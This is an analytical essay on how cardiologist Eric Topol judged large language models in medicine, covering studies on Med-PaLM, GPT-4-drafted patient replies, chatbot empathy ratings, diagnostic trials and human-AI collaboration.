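# Eric Topol on large language models in medicine: promise and errors

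## From Deep Medicine to GPT-4: Topol's first judgement of language models, 2019 to spring 2023

Eric Topol is an American cardiologist who has written for many years about how computers will change medicine. He founded and directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute in La Jolla, California, and is executive vice president of Scripps Research, which Cameron (2026), in *Eric Topol*, describes as the largest nonprofit biomedical research institute in the United States. He has written four best-selling books on the future of medicine and publishes a weekly newsletter and podcast, *Ground Truths*. Since early 2023 he has used the newsletter to assess large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and hold conversations. He is not a computer scientist. In Woebot Health's *A.I. & Healthcare*, a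 spring 2023 interview on the website of a company that made a mental-health chatbot, he said that genomics and then smartphone sensors had given medicine more data than it could analyse, that AI looked like the solution, and that he had taught himself the subject alongside people who knew it.

Topol set out his hopes for AI in *Deep Medicine* (2019). The publisher's summary, reprinted in shkspr.mobi's *Book Review*, says that doctors are too distracted and overwhelmed to connect with their patients, and that errors and misdiagnoses are common. AI was supposed to reduce errors by reading scans and records accurately, and to give doctors more time with patients by taking over clerical work. Topol calls this time the "gift of time", and in the Woebot Health interview he blamed electronic records for turning doctors into "data clerks". But software can't ensure that doctors spend the saved time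 with their patients, since a hospital can fill it with more appointments. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Topol (2026) again wrote of more accurate diagnosis and a more humane relationship between doctor and patient, along with disease prevention.

### Image AI and language models

In 2019 medical AI mostly meant systems that read images such as X-rays, retinal photographs and pathology slides. To build one, developers gather tens or hundreds of thousands of images, have experts label what each one shows, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Topol said on the radio programme Science Friday that such a system can do as well as a specialist or better. But it does only one job. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), which Topol co-wrote, gives the example of a program trained on chest X-rays labelled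 as pneumonia or no pneumonia. It can detect only pneumonia and cannot write the radiologist's report. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical use, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

An LLM learns from ordinary text, which supplies the answers, so experts don't need to label anything. Developers give the program a passage, hide the next word, have the program predict it, and adjust the program's internal numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM had 540 billion of these adjustable numbers (parameters) and learned from 780 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from web pages, books, news articles, computer code and social media. A program that gets good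 at predicting how a sentence about kidney failure and metformin ends has learned some pharmacology, though nobody set out to teach it any.

The same procedure accounts for the errors, because training rewards likely continuations, which are not always true. On subjects that many texts cover well, likely sentences are mostly true. When a sentence calls for a fact that the model has no source for, the model can still invent something plausible that reads as smoothly as the text around it. Researchers call this a hallucination, or sometimes a confabulation. Developers reduce the problem with further training on good answers, but they have not removed it.

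In *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the transcript of an appointment with a 20-year-old runner who had anorexia, and asked it to write the doctor's note. In the transcript, the clinician measures the patient's height as 5 feet 5 inches and weighs her, but doesn't read the weight aloud. GPT-4 nevertheless wrote that her body-mass index was 14.8. A busy doctor might sign the note because that number is believable for a severely underweight patient.

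When Lee and colleagues opened a separate session and asked GPT-4 to check the note against the transcript, it identified the unsupported figure. They offered this kind of rereading as one remedy. In the rest of their example, however, the clinician supplies the missing weight, 87 pounds, and GPT-4 rewrites the note to say that the weight and height result in "a BMI of 14.8", when the correct figure is about 14.5. The difference would not change the patient's treatment, but the corrected note now presents an invented number as the result of a calculation. Lee and colleagues ran these examples in December 2022 on a prerelease version, and they report that the version OpenAI released in March 2023 no longer produced the original hallucination.

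### The Med-PaLM figures

Topol published his first long assessment of LLMs, *When M.D. is a Machine Doctor* (Topol, 2023), in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. In it, he described three attempts to test AI on medical exams. A Chinese system, Xiaoyi, scored 456 on the national licensing exam in 2017, where the pass mark was 360. It recalled facts well but did poorly on patient cases. A commercial image AI reached 79.5% accuracy on practice sets from a British radiology exam, compared with 84.8% for 26 radiologists who had recently passed the exam. Topol called Google's subsequent work on Med-PaLM, a medical version of PaLM, a "giant step."

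He gave three sets of figures for it, all from the work of Singhal and colleagues, but misinterpreted two of the three. He said the model had improved from 50% to 67.6% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, had matched doctors in answering medical questions (92.6% against 92.9%), and gave answers about as safe as theirs (possible harm at 5.9% against 5.7%).

The Google team worked with three related models. PaLM was the general one, and Flan-PaLM was PaLM after further training in following instructions. Med-PaLM was Flan-PaLM with a short learned prefix, which the team tuned on 40 example answers from clinicians to improve the model's replies to patients' questions. The 67.6% exam score was Flan-PaLM's, on multiple-choice questions in the style of the licensing exam. The team had the model work through each question 11 times and kept the most common answer. Without this vote,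 it scored 60.3%. On a harder version with five options instead of four, it scored 62.0%.

Topol wrote of "PaLM catapulting from 50% accuracy to 67.6%", as if one model had improved by 17 points. The lower score, 50.3%, belonged to PubMedGPT, another group's model with 2.7 billion parameters. Plain PaLM already scored 58.9% in the Google team's own tests. The 67.6% was a real advance on the best previous result, but it came from a model about 200 times larger. Moor and colleagues, including Topol, correctly credited the score to Flan-PaLM three months later.

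He misread the 92.6% more seriously. Topol described it as "92.6% of doctors saying the MED-PaLM chatbot was right". The figure is actually the share of Med-PaLM's answers that a clinician judged to be in line with scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues chose 140 health questions that members of the public ask and collected answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source, with one clinician judging each answer. The panel's answers scored 92.9%. With 140 questions, the gap between the two scores is less than one answer and the margin of error is about four points either way, so the result is consistent with rough equality or a modest lead for either side.

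The preprint that Topol read put Med-PaLM at 92.6% in one place and 92.9% in another, and gave two different pairs of figures for harm. The final version, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), has the numbers that Topol used, along with several that he left out.

| Share of answers judged to be… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians | In the text of Topol's essay? |
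|---|---|---|---|---|
| in line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% | Yes, as a share of doctors |
| potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% | Yes |
| carrying inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% | No |
| missing important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% | No |
| helpful, according to lay readers | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% | No |

Topol reported the harm figures accurately, and they correspond to about eight answers out of 140 on each side. They are a fairly weak measure of harm, though, because no patient acted on the answers. The raters had to imagine someone doing so and estimate what might follow, and Singhal and colleagues call the ratings subjective.

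Topol's most serious omission is the row on incorrect content. Raters found something that should not have been there in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, or about 26 of 140, against two of the clinicians' answers. That gap is far too wide to be chance, whereas the near-ties he did report could easily be. The medical tuning seems to have made this problem slightly worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it taught the model to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. An answer can agree with consensus overall and still contain a wrong sentence, so a reader who saw only the 92.6% figure for agreement with consensus would think too highly of Med-PaLM.

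The exam score and the near-ties came from different models. Flan-PaLM, which scored 67.6% on the exam, wrote answers that raters judged potentially harmful almost a third of the time. The Google work therefore contained good evidence that exam scores are a poor measure of how safe a model's advice is, but Topol's summary hid that evidence by attributing all the results to one system. He did quote the team's verdict that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians", but he left out the numbers behind it.

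The 67.6% score was out of date almost at once as a measure of the technology. According to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on the same questions by June 2023 and GPT-4 passed 90%. As of 2026, leading models score so close to the maximum that such questions barely distinguish them.

### What he concluded in January 2023

Topol's conclusions were more cautious than his summary of the data. He warned readers not to take the phrase "language understanding" at face value. LLMs find patterns in text, he wrote, but "they really don't connect words to meaning", which can lead to fabrication and gross misunderstandings. He also noted that large medical datasets were scarce and computing power expensive, and he called the hype extraordinary. The absence of the 18.7% figure is even odder because it would have been the best available support for his warning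 about fabrication.

In the same essay, however, he wrote that AI was starting to incorporate "medical reasoning skills". He didn't explain what kind of reasoning can do without meaning, so the two views are hard to reconcile. Singhal and colleagues tested whether a model's answers show when it is unsure. They had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. When they excluded the 45% of questions with the most disagreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. The model's outputs therefore carry some information about when it is likely to be wrong, which suggests a bit more than blind pattern-matching, although a patient who asks once and gets one confident answer doesn't see that information.

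Topol was emphatic that machines would "augment" clinicians, not replace them, but he asserted this more than he argued for it. He pointed out that passing a test is different from holding a licence. That is true, but it would not stop a much better model from taking over much of a doctor's work. His prediction seems to rest on the premise of *Deep Medicine*, that the human relationship is the part of medicine most worth saving.

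### GPT-4 and the generalist model

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That day, in *Multimodal AI for medicine, simplified*, Topol singled out its ability to combine text with images. Image AI had dealt with one kind of data at a time, and he had long wanted a system that could take in a patient's records, scans, genome and sensor readings together. In the Woebot Health interview, he called GPT-4 the first model to handle more than one kind of data, but added that nobody had yet done this in medicine.

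Topol somewhat overstated this. Moor and colleagues cite an earlier model, Gato, that could already chat, caption images and control a robot arm. In January Topol had described foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) as multimodal in general, but Moor and colleagues point out that GPT-3 and PaLM, the ones with some medical reasoning ability, were not. The three examples that Lee and colleagues chose to show GPT-4's use in medicine also contain only text.

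Later that March, Topol reviewed *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, a book about GPT-4 by Peter Lee, the journalist Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. His review was titled "The GPT-x Revolution in Medicine". Marginal Revolution's *GPT-4 Does the Medical Rounds* (2023) quotes two passages from it. In one, Kohane judges GPT-4's clinical performance to be "better than many doctors I've observed". In the other, Topol says he had expected machines to find empathy very difficult, but many of the exchanges suggested they could express it and even coach clinicians in it. Marginal Revolution adds that the review offers little information beyond these passages.

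The evidence behind this enthusiasm was weaker than the evidence on Med-PaLM. The Google study, whatever its faults, had blinded raters and a comparison with clinicians, while Kohane's verdict was one experienced doctor's impression after some months of use. Lee was Microsoft's corporate vice president for research, and he writes in *The AI Revolution in Medicine* that Microsoft and OpenAI had assigned him to find out how the system might affect healthcare. Their observations may still be right, but the authors chose which exchanges to print, and readers can't tell how many dull or mistaken ones they left out.

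On 12 April 2023 *Nature* published a paper by Moor and colleagues, which Topol supervised jointly with Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. It is a proposal and reports no experiment. The journal received it in November 2022 and accepted it in February, before GPT-4 was released, so it does not draw on that model. Moor and colleagues describe a future "generalist medical AI" that a user could set a new task in plain English, with no retraining. It could accept and produce any mixture of text, images, laboratory results and other data. It would also represent medical knowledge formally, so that it could reason about cases unlike any it had seen and explain its answers. A doctor might ask it whether a mass on a brain scan is more likely a tumour or an abscess, or have it draft notes from a conversation with a patient.

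The section on risks is the stronger half of the paper, because it shows how the dangers follow from the same flexibility that makes the idea attractive:

- Testers can check a pneumonia detector on pneumonia. They cannot anticipate all the ways in which a system might fail when its users invent the tasks.
- One radiologist can verify a reading of one scan. An answer that combines scans, pathology, treatment advice and references to the literature might need a whole panel of specialists to judge it.
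- Bias, meaning systematically worse output for some groups of patients, may grow with the size of the model, and huge datasets are hard to inspect for it.
- Larger models are more prone to memorise their training data and repeat it, which could expose patients' records.
- Many applications would share one underlying model, so a single flaw would spread to all of them.

The newsletter that Topol sent out the same day was blunter. Bill Russell, a former chief information officer of a hospital system, read most of it aloud on his podcast. According to the transcript in Russell (2023), in *Today*, it listed hallucinations, bias, misinformation, privacy and security, regulation, and a lack of validation in prospective clinical trials. Topol considered it essential to keep a human in the loop, meaning a clinician who reviews the model's output knowing that it can make things up. The *Nature* paper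 is slightly at odds with this. In their passage on chatbots for patients, Moor and colleagues suggest that chatbots could reduce or even remove the need for human experts, with a counsellor available on request. Perhaps Topol meant the rule for the present and the paper for later, but he didn't say when one would replace the other. In the Woebot Health interview, he expected hallucination to decline but said "it will never get perfect".

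Matthew Holt of *The Health Care Blog*, who admired the newsletter, responded that day with a more basic worry in *Can we trust ChatGPT to get the basics right?* He had asked ChatGPT about the historical performance of the stock market, which is simple to calculate from well-known figures, and it had got the answer wrong. He wrote that he would be extremely concerned if a program that could supposedly pass medical exams made the same sort of mistake about a clinical question. This is thin evidence about GPT-4, since it concerns one non-medical question and an older model. But the anorexia note, produced by a version of GPT-4, contains the same kind of error. The note also shows how much Topol was asking of the human in the loop. A doctor who reads it for clinical sense will find nothing wrong, and will catch the mistake only by recalculating the body-mass index, which is the sort of chore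 the software was meant to take away.

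## Patient messages, empathy and missed diagnoses, 2023 to 2024

American patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, cite an estimate that each message adds 2.3 minutes of work in the record system. They tested whether ChatGPT could write good answers to patients' questions, and their study appeared on 28 April 2023, about two weeks after *Nature* published the proposal for a generalist medical AI.

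The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer questions from the public. They could not use real patient portal messages because ChatGPT did not comply with American health privacy rules. Each exchange paired a question with a physician's reply from October 2022. That December, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three of five clinicians read each question with both answers, in random order and with anything that revealed the author removed. They picked the better answer and rated both for quality and empathy.

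The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, against 22.1% of the doctors', and found 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6%. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words to the doctors' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62%. Many of those replies were still much shorter than ChatGPT's, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining preference is due to length.

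One of the published examples suggests that tone or length can outweigh content. A runner had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The three raters scored the physician's reply, a list of warning signs, slightly higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), but all preferred ChatGPT's, which they found far more empathetic. In another example, ChatGPT told someone who had swallowed a toothpick that, without symptoms, "it is safe to assume that the toothpick has passed". This answer scored 4.67 for quality, although a lack of symptoms doesn't show that the toothpick has passed.

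Answers on a public forum are a poor proxy for doctors' replies to their own patients. The Reddit volunteers answered strangers in their spare time, without access to medical records or a duty to follow up. A doctor's own patients often write about refills, test results or an earlier appointment, and a short reply may be enough for someone the doctor already knows. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, and add that the five raters were co-authors and that nobody separately checked the answers for accuracy or invented information. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* made the same criticism about accuracy.

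Topol wrote about the study on the day it came out. *Answering Patient Questions* (2023), a Guts and Growth blog post that quotes him at length, shows that he assessed the study more carefully than he had assessed Med-PaLM. He called the results "pretty striking" and reported them correctly. He also pointed out that the doctors were not treating the people whose questions they answered, and that the study had not tested a chatbot and a physician working together.

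### GPT-4 drafts for cancer patients

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) tested that combination in *The effect of using a large language model*. They had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered messages on their own, and later edited GPT-4's drafts into replies fit to send. Two doctors assessed each of 56 cases and one doctor assessed each of the other 44, for a total of 156 assessments.

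In 120 of these assessments (76.9%), the doctor felt the draft had improved efficiency, but the study did not time the doctors. In 11 assessments (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%), a risk of death. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the severe-harm figure as about 7% of drafts, but it is a percentage of assessments. Two doctors assessed some of the same drafts, so the 11 warnings of severe harm could concern between six and 11 drafts.

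In most of the harmful drafts, GPT-4 misjudged the urgency. It often had the medical facts right but failed at triage, the decision about how soon a person needs care and where. An exam of medical knowledge could easily miss this weakness.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, while GPT-4's drafts averaged 169. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice but less often included instructions to come in. After doctors edited the drafts, the replies still averaged 160 words, and their content was much closer to the drafts than to the doctors' unaided replies. Agreement between doctors also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

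Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessments instead of using the drafts to express their own. That would be overreliance, which means accepting a model's output without checking it enough. The rise in agreement doesn't prove this, because careful editors who start from the same text will also produce similar texts. The missing instructions are more worrying. If the edited replies also left them out, as the replies' resemblance to the drafts suggests, some patients would have received different advice because the doctor started from a draft. Chen and colleagues want regulators' standards for medical devices to apply to such systems, and they cite a 2023 article on regulation that Topol wrote with Meskó.

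Hospitals had meanwhile begun using GPT-4 to draft replies to patient messages. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues review, staff used about 12% to 36% of the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but staff reported less exhaustion.

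These results are partly out of date, since newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from the health-records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while customised systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer drafts less, but Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time.

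### Topol's change of mind on empathy

In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, Lantos writes that thoughtful physicians used to assume machines would do the paperwork and doctors would supply the humanity, because machines could never be empathic. He takes the subtitle of *Deep Medicine* as an expression of that hope. Topol began to doubt the assumption in March 2023, when he reviewed the book about GPT-4, but he didn't abandon it all at once.

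In *Machines and empathy in medicine*, an October 2023 essay for *The Lancet*, Topol (2023) still sharply distinguished doctors from software, writing that doctors' care and compassion lay "in direct contrast to what software or machines can offer." *Artificial intelligence could help restore the essential humaneness in medicine* (Adarbehova, 2023) summarises his argument, which was again the "gift of time", with chatbots also answering some of patients' questions.

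Two months later he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, for his podcast. The episode's title, given in Play Podcasts' *Ground Truths*, includes the claim about LLMs that "They Understand and Have Empathy". This conflicts with Topol's earlier position on empathy, and with his statement in January of that year that LLMs don't connect words to meaning. Healio's *Topol* (2024) reports that in April 2024 he told a meeting of internists, "I thought we would never say that a machine would have more empathy".

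Topol's own position is more modest than the podcast's title. In his 2026 *Daedalus* essay, he says that he had not considered that machines could facilitate empathy, but he also says plainly that AI isn't empathetic, though it can produce language that makes people feel understood. He thinks this matters because patients who perceive empathy do better, but he gives no source for that claim. Distinguishing empathy from empathetic language is sensible because it lets him take the ratings seriously without supposing that a program cares about anyone.

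Topol's main evidence is a review of 15 studies, all but two of which favoured chatbots over clinicians. He describes these as patients' reports about their own text conversations. But in the early messaging studies, the raters were often not the patients. Ayers and colleagues had clinicians rate the replies, and a plastic surgery study by Soroudi and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, had medical students rate empathy. The results also vary. When Reynolds and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with real replies from dermatologists' inboxes, both physicians and non-physicians mostly preferred the dermatologists' replies, which also scored higher for empathy.

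Raters usually don't know who wrote an answer, but a patient may well know. Robinson and colleagues found that replies labelled as human scored higher for empathy than replies labelled as a chatbot's. In a much larger survey by Cavalier and colleagues, telling people that AI wrote a reply reduced their satisfaction only slightly, and they still preferred the AI's replies. The label therefore probably lowers a chatbot's ratings somewhat without cancelling its advantage in writing.

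Topol wants more than this in the clinic. He wants doctors to look at their patients and touch them, and patients to trust them as a result. Ratings of text don't measure facial expression, tone of voice or touch, where many doctors probably do best. They do show that busy doctors write curt messages and that an LLM can write warmer ones. A model can also make a doctor's own writing kinder, as in the Tai-Seale pilot, where some physicians kept the pleasantries from the drafts and rewrote the substance.

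Topol also expects AI to coach doctors on how they talk with patients. He imagines a doctor getting feedback from a program that has reviewed a visit, such as "Why did you interrupt Mrs. Jones after nine seconds?" This could work, but it would need its own test, with patients judging doctors who had and hadn't received the coaching.

### The argument about diagnostic error

In January 2024 Topol published *Toward the eradication of medical diagnostic errors* in *Science*. He cites an estimate that diagnostic errors, such as mistaking a clot in the lung for pneumonia, kill or permanently disable almost 800,000 Americans a year. In 2015 the US National Academies estimated that 5% of adults experience a diagnostic error each year, and Topol saw no sign of improvement since then, even though doctors now order more scans and laboratory tests.

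Guts and Growth's *Medical Diagnostic Errors* (2024) quotes Topol as saying that one important reason for diagnostic errors is "failure to consider the diagnosis when evaluating the patient." A doctor who never thinks of a clot won't order the scan that would show it. Topol argues that AI can improve accuracy and will increasingly give second opinions. He contrasts quick, intuitive judgement with the slower, deliberate kind that psychologists call System 2, and he expects machines to supply more of the deliberate kind. He says that eradicating error is unattainable but worth pursuing, and that "We are certainly not there yet."

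The first step relies on an estimate of diagnostic error, which varies a good deal with the method. The exact number matters little to the argument, because even a much lower figure would leave a serious problem. The weaker part of the argument is the evidence that AI can help.

Topol had evidence from randomised trials for image AI. Across 33 trials of colonoscopy, AI cut the number of missed polyps and adenomas by more than half and added about 10 seconds to the inspection. In a large mammography trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. These trials are strong evidence that AI helps doctors see what is there, but the patients were already having the right examination. They provide little evidence about cases in which the doctor never considers the diagnosis, the failure central to Topol's argument.

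LLMs address that failure more directly, since they can suggest conditions that the doctor has overlooked. Topol relied on a Google preprint that he had discussed with Hinton the day after it appeared. It compared an LLM with 20 internists at listing possible diagnoses for more than 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The LLM scored 59.1% and the unaided doctors 33.6%. Topol told Hinton that this was perhaps the best report yet on medical diagnosis, and Hinton looked forward to a family doctor that had "seen a hundred million patients".

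The result is impressive, but the study used case vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. Somebody had already examined each patient, ordered tests and selected the relevant findings, which is much of the work of diagnosis. The journal also picks unusual cases. Manrai and Rodman wrote in the health news outlet STAT that about 15 diseases account for half of the serious harm from misdiagnosis, and that many of them are common, such as heart disease and breast cancer. A model that excels at rare cases might help less with a heart attack that looks like indigestion. The study involved randomisation, as Topol stressed, but it had no live patients and so couldn't measure health outcomes.

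Topol has also used an anecdote that Rozek (2024) retells in *As I See It*. A boy had been in pain for three years, and 17 doctors had failed to explain it. His mother asked ChatGPT, which suggested a tethered spinal cord, and surgery cured him. In Rozek's version, she entered the boy's symptoms. Manrai and Rodman say she also entered his MRI reports, so ChatGPT had results from tests that doctors had ordered. The story shows that an LLM can catch what many doctors miss, but not how often it does so, or how often it leads a family to pursue a disease the child doesn't have. Rozek is wrong to conclude that the worst an AI can do is confirm the doctor's diagnosis, because a mistaken second opinion can lead to needless tests or cause a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

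Topol was more cautious than his admirer. At the internists' meeting in April 2024, he said that LLMs could give a more complete list of possible diagnoses than doctors, but he called the research contrived and warned, "This is not real world." He also asked the Food and Drug Administration to be stricter, because companies were not publishing their studies. Later that year, a randomised trial of GPT-4 addressed whether doctors diagnose better with an LLM.

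### AMIE and the patient actors

A vignette supplies the history that a doctor would normally have to get from the patient. Google built AMIE, a conversational system, to take that history by text chat. Its researchers posted their first study in January 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2025. In the published version, Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and typed their answers without knowing whether a doctor or AMIE was asking. Specialist physicians rated the consultations and favoured AMIE on 30 of 32 measures.

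Topol's account in *Daedalus* is slightly inaccurate. He writes that AI outperformed "specialist clinicians" on 30 of 32 tasks across 150 scenarios. The score matches the published paper, but the number of scenarios is closer to the 149 in the preprint, where AMIE did better on 28 measures. More importantly, AMIE was compared with primary care physicians, and the specialists were the judges, so Topol's version makes the result sound stronger than it was.

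Topol acknowledges that the study is not representative of real practice. Few doctors diagnose strangers by typing, and the format removed the physical examination and everything a doctor notices when a patient walks in. But AMIE had to generate its own questions, so the study is better evidence for Topol's case than the journal puzzles.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

Short appointments make it easier to miss a diagnosis. Auerbach, a researcher interviewed for Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024), thought generative AI could offer useful prompts but doubted it would solve this time pressure. He was studying a cheaper remedy, the "diagnostic pause", in which a clinician stops to go through a checklist and talk to colleagues.

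Topol's answer is software that listens to the visit and writes the note, so the doctor doesn't have to type. He calls this "keyboard liberation", and told the internists that it would give them more eye contact with patients and more opportunity to examine them physically. In Inside Precision Medicine's *Humain Lens*, he recalls telling a trainee that he was lucky to be starting a career without a keyboard. Topol expects the same software to arrange tests, follow-up visits, billing and insurance approvals.

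In 2026 he wrote that such systems save clinicians time and reduce burnout, citing two studies from 2025, one a randomised trial. Judging by their titles, both studies are about clinicians' workload and well-being, so they leave open whether the time saved goes to patients.

In *Daedalus* Topol warns that administrators could use the technology to make clinicians "see more patients in less time", which he says would be destructive. He urges clinicians to organise and bargain for longer visits, as he did in a 2019 *New Yorker* essay. He would also keep in-person visits for important matters and leave others to chatbots, telehealth and virtual coaches. That requires a person or program to decide which matters are important, and misjudged urgency was the main source of harm in the GPT-4 drafts that Chen's oncologists reviewed.

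## Ahead of doctors on written cases, unreliable under stress tests: late 2024 to 2025

In February 2025 Topol argued in the *New York Times* that AI working alone often does better than doctors who use it. He based this on experiments comparing the two. About a year later, he wrote in *Daedalus* that LLMs "lack readiness for broad medical use", citing a study that altered exam questions to find out how models were getting them right.

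### The GPT-4 trial

The best-known of these experiments is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 50 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine and about half still in training. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, while the rest had only the usual sources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

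For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole form. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six cases three times, and its median score was 92%.

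GPT-4's 92% is its score on the form, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Blank boxes earn no points. An LLM fills in every box within seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case and may have left some boxes blank, so part of GPT-4's lead could come from thoroughness.

When GPT-4 worked "alone", the researchers prompting it were also more skilled at using it than the doctors were. They had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors got no training, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used an LLM less than once a month, if at all. The study also used only six cases, and the uncertainty range for GPT-4's 16-point lead over the doctors without it is 2 to 30 points.

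Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs should diagnose without supervision, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the findings. Later work has weakened this objection a little. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed practising doctors on real hospital records in a study published in *Science* in April 2026, though the model still relied only on written information.

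### When pairing people with AI helps

One trial can't show whether doctors are unusually bad at using AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, and others involved tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each gap in average performance by the spread of individual scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

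People with AI beat people without it by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

Two experiments with the same design illustrate this. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. Their hypothesis would explain both results.

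For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, the relevant comparison is with doctors alone, and the average gain over them is large. The shortfall matters only if the hospital would seriously consider leaving the doctor out. Even then the test is harsh, because the hospital has to choose between the doctor and the AI without the results that show researchers which did better. The GPT-4 trial is more discouraging than the average, since its doctors gained little or nothing even over doctors without the tool.

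Most of the pooled experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding is exploratory. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work.

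### "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now"

Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar published their *New York Times* essay under this title on 2 February 2025. They wrote that the medical community largely expected doctors and AI together to be "the best of both worlds", and that this assumption "might prove to be incorrect", as quoted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, calls this long-standing expectation the fundamental theorem of informatics.

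Topol and Rajpurkar (2025) were less tentative in the essay's companion newsletter post, *When doctors with A.I. are outperformed by A.I. alone*. They wrote that the pattern had emerged "consistently across different medical tasks", from reading chest X-rays and mammograms to making clinical decisions. Vaccaro's 2024 results support a narrower claim, that AI alone tends to outperform a person using AI when it was already better than the person alone.

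Topol and Rajpurkar attributed this mainly to distrust. In a passage that MIT News reprints, they say doctors "aren't completely comfortable with A.I. and still doubt its utility". They drew on an MIT study of radiologists, apparently *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which Rajpurkar co-wrote. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, the AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists in the experiment, but giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance.

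The radiologists did give the AI's predictions too little weight, as the essay implies. But they also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the doctor and the program, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. The AI's help improved the radiologists' readings when its predictions were confident but made them worse when its predictions were uncertain, a problem that trusting the AI more would not fix.

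Distrust is an even less certain explanation for the GPT-4 trial's result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial never measured why the doctors failed to benefit. Goh and colleagues, who ran the trial, mostly suspected poor prompting. If they were right, the remedy would be to train doctors to use the model or to give them software with good prompts built in.

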